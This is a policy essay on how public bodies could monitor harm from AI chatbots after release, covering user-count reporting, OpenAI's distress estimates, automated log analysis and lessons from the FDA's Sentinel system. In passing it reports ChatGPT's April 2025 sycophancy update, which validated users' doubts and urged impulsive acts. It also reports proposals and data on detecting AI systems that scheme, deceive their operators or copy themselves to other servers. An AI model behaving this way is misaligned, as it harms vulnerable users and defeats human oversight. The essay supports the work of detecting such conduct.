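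Part of this needs no new law in Europe. The Commission can already ask a search engine for an up-to-date user count and an explanation of how the company calculated it, but the count is still a six-month average. Dropping the average would help more than publishing the figures more often. If OpenAI had reported monthly totals for ChatGPT's search function, the Commission would probably have seen it pass 45 million users in February or March 2025.

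Companies will object that monthly figures reveal trade secrets. A competitor could see which country or feature is growing and copy the strategy, and a listed company's figures might move its share price. These are reasonable objections to publishing the detailed figures, but companies could send them to the safety body in confidence, and the body could publish rounded totals three months later.

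Total counts pose little risk to privacy, but more accurate ones can require more tracking. A company has to link a person's phone to their laptop to avoid counting them twice, and it has to estimate or check ages to count minors properly. The Digital Services Act does not require companies to track individuals for its count, and a safety body would likewise be wise to accept some double counting to limit tracking. A 10% error that stays the same from month to month has little effect on an estimate of growth.

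Giving researchers access to a service's data could show what people use it for, which a user count cannot. From January 2027, vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks in the EU. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, will have a right to publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain. This second right is much less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, where posts are public, because nearly everything of interest on a chatbot is in private conversations.

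Those conversations are some of the most sensitive records a company holds, and removing names doesn't make them anonymous if a user has described their job, town and illness. The method of Chatterji and colleagues offers a way to protect users' privacy. Outside researchers could write the categories, the company could apply them to its logs, and only totals would leave its servers. The researchers would have to trust that the company had used the full logs. An auditor could test this by creating a few hundred accounts with known conversations and checking that the software classified them correctly.

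A government could judge monthly reporting by how soon the safety body learns that a service has passed a threshold. The delay was at least eight months for ChatGPT's search function, and with monthly totals it should be no more than about six weeks. The figures should also roughly match an independent survey. If a company reports five million adult users in Britain and a large survey suggests ten million, the body should find out why. A harder test is whether the body changes any decisions because of the figures, for example by moving a fast-growing companion app to the front of the testing queue. If it has changed none after two years, the government should drop the requirement or collect something more useful.

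## Can a public body detect harm among users in time?

A safety body can use a service's user count to see how many people it could harm. The body then has to work out how many the service will actually harm, preferably before release, but this is nearly impossible for rare harms.

Suppose a service has one billion weekly users and seriously harms one in a million of them each week, or 1,000 people. Testers who simulate 10,000 users for a week each would have about a 99% chance of finding no case. They would need to simulate about three million users to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

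The calculation assumes that simulated users are as varied as real ones and that their results are independent. Three million users generated from a few hundred scripts would be much less informative than three million who met those conditions. But testers need far fewer simulated users if they know who is at risk. If all the harm falls on one user in 1,000, say people in a manic episode, testers who simulate only such people need about 3,000.

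Many tests barely cover harm among users. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that self-harm and suicidal thoughts made up less than 0.7% of the queries in the health test sets it examined. Only 9 of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts came from tests built as conversations, which is how people use chatbots. Simulated users can't be harmed, so testers have to judge whether replies look dangerous, and they may miss harm that builds up over weeks.

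In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so eager to please that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update within days and acknowledged in *Expanding on sycophancy* that it hadn't caught the problem before launch. Its investigators were searching users' conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times.

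Monitoring after release works only if the public body learns of enough cases. If the number of people harmed by an AI service rises from 1,000 a week to 1,200, a body that sees every case will notice almost at once, because chance usually moves a count of 1,000 by only about 30. A body that hears of one case in 100 will see its weekly count rise from about 10 to 12, but chance usually moves a count of 10 by about 3. Even if it knew the old rate exactly, it would need about three months to be fairly sure of the rise, and by then the service would have harmed about 2,400 more people than at the old rate.

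### OpenAI's estimates of distress

The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column converts the shares into numbers of people using a base of 800 million weekly users, as the newsletter Platformer did.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
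| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in conversation, asked outside clinicians to review them, and measured how often the signs appeared in real use. It called the results its best current estimates and warned that small differences in method could change them a lot.

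The warning is justified, because false alarms are a serious problem when the condition being counted is rare. A detector might catch 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flag only 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 of whom have the signs, it would correctly flag 630 and wrongly flag about 1,000. Most of the flags would be wrong, and the raw count would be more than double the true one. A careful company would correct for this, but OpenAI did not publish the error rates outsiders would need to check whether it did.

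Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. About 5% of American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users. Some of them may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. To estimate the service's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or compare users of different versions of the model.

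OpenAI does not seem to have updated these shares since, and gave no new ones in its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February. Its later figures concern the model's behaviour, such as a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant. In October 2026 the company published its first report on teenagers. They use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. That small group matters more than the average because OpenAI has had trouble keeping its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

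### Searching conversations automatically

Only the company can search users' conversations, and it can do so without having employees read them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude using software that summarised and grouped them. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or take over personal decisions. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

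The study measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because chat logs rarely show what happened to users afterward. Privacy limits also restricted the researchers to single conversations, so they could not track whether one person's delusions worsened over a month. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because the models had changed or because different people were leaving ratings.

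OpenAI has tried a method that doesn't require anyone to name the harm in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how models search past conversations for users whose mood gets worse, then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, ChatGPT had written a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. Newer models were better at these investigations than older ones.

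But the method starts from unhappy users, and Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially harmful conversations more favorably than usual. Someone whose chatbot confirms that he is a prophet may be very pleased with it. A monitor that relied on falling mood or on complaints would probably miss him until much later.

Companies also have to act on what their software finds. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing content.

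### Evidence from outside the company

Anyone can consult the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from news stories. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, runs a public monitor that scans the news automatically. Both can reveal a new kind of failure and show that it has happened in several places. Neither can measure how common the failure is, because the count rises when journalists take more interest and because a death in Ohio is more likely to get into an English-language database than one in rural Indonesia.

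A consumer agency can receive complaints before a journalist reports the harm, but only from people who know that something went wrong and whom to tell. Clinicians can recognise a pattern that a patient can't, such as three admissions in a month for delusions that developed in long chats, but they depend on what patients tell them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, so no reporting system for doctors would have picked up the warning.

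Court records give the most detail on single cases, because a judge can order a company to hand over full conversations and internal emails. A California court has combined a number of mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, which should make any pattern among them easier to see. But lawyers pick cases they think they can win, and the evidence may take years to become public, a delay that state attorneys general also face.

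Outsiders can also test a product after release. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. According to Reuters, Common Sense answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced an alert promptly, though accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations eventually did. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a family can wrongly believe for a few hours that the alerts are on.

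In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues proposed using public sources to catch a different danger, AI systems that act outside human control. They list 12 observable traces and give priority to three kinds of search:

- conversations that users post online, which may show a model scheming or deceiving them;
- internet records that could reveal an AI system making unexpected connections or copying itself to other servers;
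- gaps between what a system tells its operators and what it actually does.

They interviewed 14 specialists about whether this could work, but did not test the methods on confirmed cases of lost control. The best evidence they cite comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that collected more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold. This shows that the first kind of search can find cases. It is weaker evidence that models were scheming more often, because people are more likely to post strange conversations than dull ones, and many more people were using AI agents by March.

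Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitor with members in several countries and no industry funding. It could start work without any company's permission, which is an advantage. But they accept that detecting the most severe cases would probably require companies' own data.

### How drug regulators do it

Medicine has had the same problem for decades, because a drug trial with 3,000 patients will usually miss a side effect that affects one in 50,000. Doctors and patients in the United States can report a suspected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) describes a public dashboard that opened in March and has more than 32 million reports.

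These reports have much the same weaknesses as complaints about chatbots. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* cautions that the product may not have caused the event, and that popular products may attract more reports because more people use them. Many events also go unreported, so nobody can calculate the rate of events from the reports alone.

The FDA therefore has a second system, Sentinel, which queries health insurance records. Insurers and health systems keep their own data in a common format and run the agency's analyses on it. They are adding new data on about 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* explains that the records cover prescriptions dispensed, medical visits and hospital stays during known periods of enrolment. This lets the agency count how many people took a drug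 and for how long, and compare their outcomes with those of people who didn't take it.

The FDA used both kinds of evidence in a case involving nadolol, a beta-blocker. Its staff found a published report of a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with the drug. They then used Sentinel to see how many children took beta-blockers and how often this happened. The agency later approved a warning on the labels, according to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). When a warning isn't enough, the FDA can restrict a drug's use or, in rare cases, remove it from the market, as *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab* notes.

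Sentinel has been less useful for finding problems that nobody suspected. Its automatic searches had produced two statistically significant alerts by the end of 2024, and the FDA closed both after a preliminary look. Sentinel was also slow to build. Congress ordered it in 2007, three years after the painkiller Vioxx left the market for raising the risk of heart attacks, and the FDA launched the full system in 2016.

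The Vioxx case is a warning that some harms from AI could be hard to detect. Doctors notice when a baby on a beta-blocker has a seizure, because that is unusual. They are much less likely to suspect a painkiller like Vioxx when a 65-year-old has a heart attack, because heart attacks are common at that age. Individual reports should be fairly good at revealing delusions that a patient built up with a chatbot, since these are also unusual. But depression and suicide are common among people who have never used a chatbot, so detecting a small increase would take comparisons between large groups.

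AI monitors lack three things that make those comparisons possible for drugs. The first is a reliable count of who used which service and how much, because companies publish user totals irregularly and health records don't include chatbot use. The second is a stable product. A nadolol tablet stays the same from March to October, but OpenAI can replace ChatGPT's default model several times in that period. The third is an agreed definition of harm. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time.

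AI companies have an advantage over drug companies in detecting harm because they can record every message and which version of the model answered it, while a drug company never sees a patient take a pill. They can also replace a bad update within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Most of the information needed for a fast warning system already exists, but a public body can't see it.

### Proposals for access

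In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose that officials link information on which businesses and sectors build on a model, what people use the resulting products for, and what incidents follow. A government could request data on the volume of use by sector and region, the share of requests that concern therapy or medical questions, and how often a system uses tools such as a web browser. If reports of harm from therapy chats doubled, it could then check whether the number of such chats had doubled too.

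They suggest starting with voluntary requests and using legislation for safety-critical information. Britain has precedents for both. Payment companies give its statistics office aggregated data, and a 2017 law lets the office require figures from businesses. Voluntary requests are quicker, but the companies with the most to hide are likely to send less than others.

Governments have adopted only parts of this since 2024. The EU, California and New York have passed laws requiring reports of serious incidents, and from January 2027 researchers will be able to request some data on ChatGPT under European law. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots comes closest to routine monitoring of distress. It requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Annual totals are too infrequent to catch a bad update in time, and a rise could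 mean either that more users were in danger or that the chatbot had become better at noticing them. No government appears to receive regular figures that connect use, model version and harm.

### Privacy and a trial

The strongest objection to giving governments more data is that people may stop telling chatbots things they tell nobody else if they think officials are listening, and some will have nowhere else to turn. False alarms make this worse. In the example with one billion users, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each week would flag a million people to find at most 1,000 who had come to serious harm. A government could also use a system built to find suicidal users to look for protesters or undocumented migrants.

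Sentinel suggests letting the company run the analysis and give officials only totals, with small groups left out. This deals with most of the danger from officials, but users would still have to trust the company, and the law would have to bar the government from asking for individual records later. Researchers also can't use totals to connect a conversation to a hospital visit. They would need volunteers who agree to link their chats to their health records.

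A government could test whether such a system works before making it permanent. OpenAI could begin by running its current detectors on whatever conversations it still holds from the weeks around the April 2025 update. An outside body would decide beforehand what result should raise an alarm, then check whether the detectors would have raised one, and on which day. Sheahan's method has already reproduced well-known differences between three ChatGPT models from conversations alone, so the test has a reasonable chance of success.

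The next stage would use updates. Companies often release these gradually, so they could choose at random which users get one first. Suppose two million people have the new version, two million still have the old one, and 3,000 of those with the old version (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning in a week. If the new version raised that number by 10%, to 3,300, the gap would be nearly four times what chance normally produces, and the body could detect it after one week. Because the groups would otherwise be alike, the update would be the likely cause.

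The body would also have to check that flagged conversations are related to real harm. If one volunteer in 500 went to an emergency department for self-harm in a year, a panel of 100,000 would include about 200 cases. That should be enough to show whether the flags predict such visits, but far too few to detect a bad update within weeks.

The government can test the privacy objection in the same trial. It could announce the monitoring and start it in half the country's regions three months before the rest, then survey people in both halves about whether they still discuss personal crises with a chatbot. It could also pay specialists to try to identify individuals from the published totals. If the specialists succeeded, or if people in the monitored regions had become much less willing to confide, the government should not extend the system to the other half.
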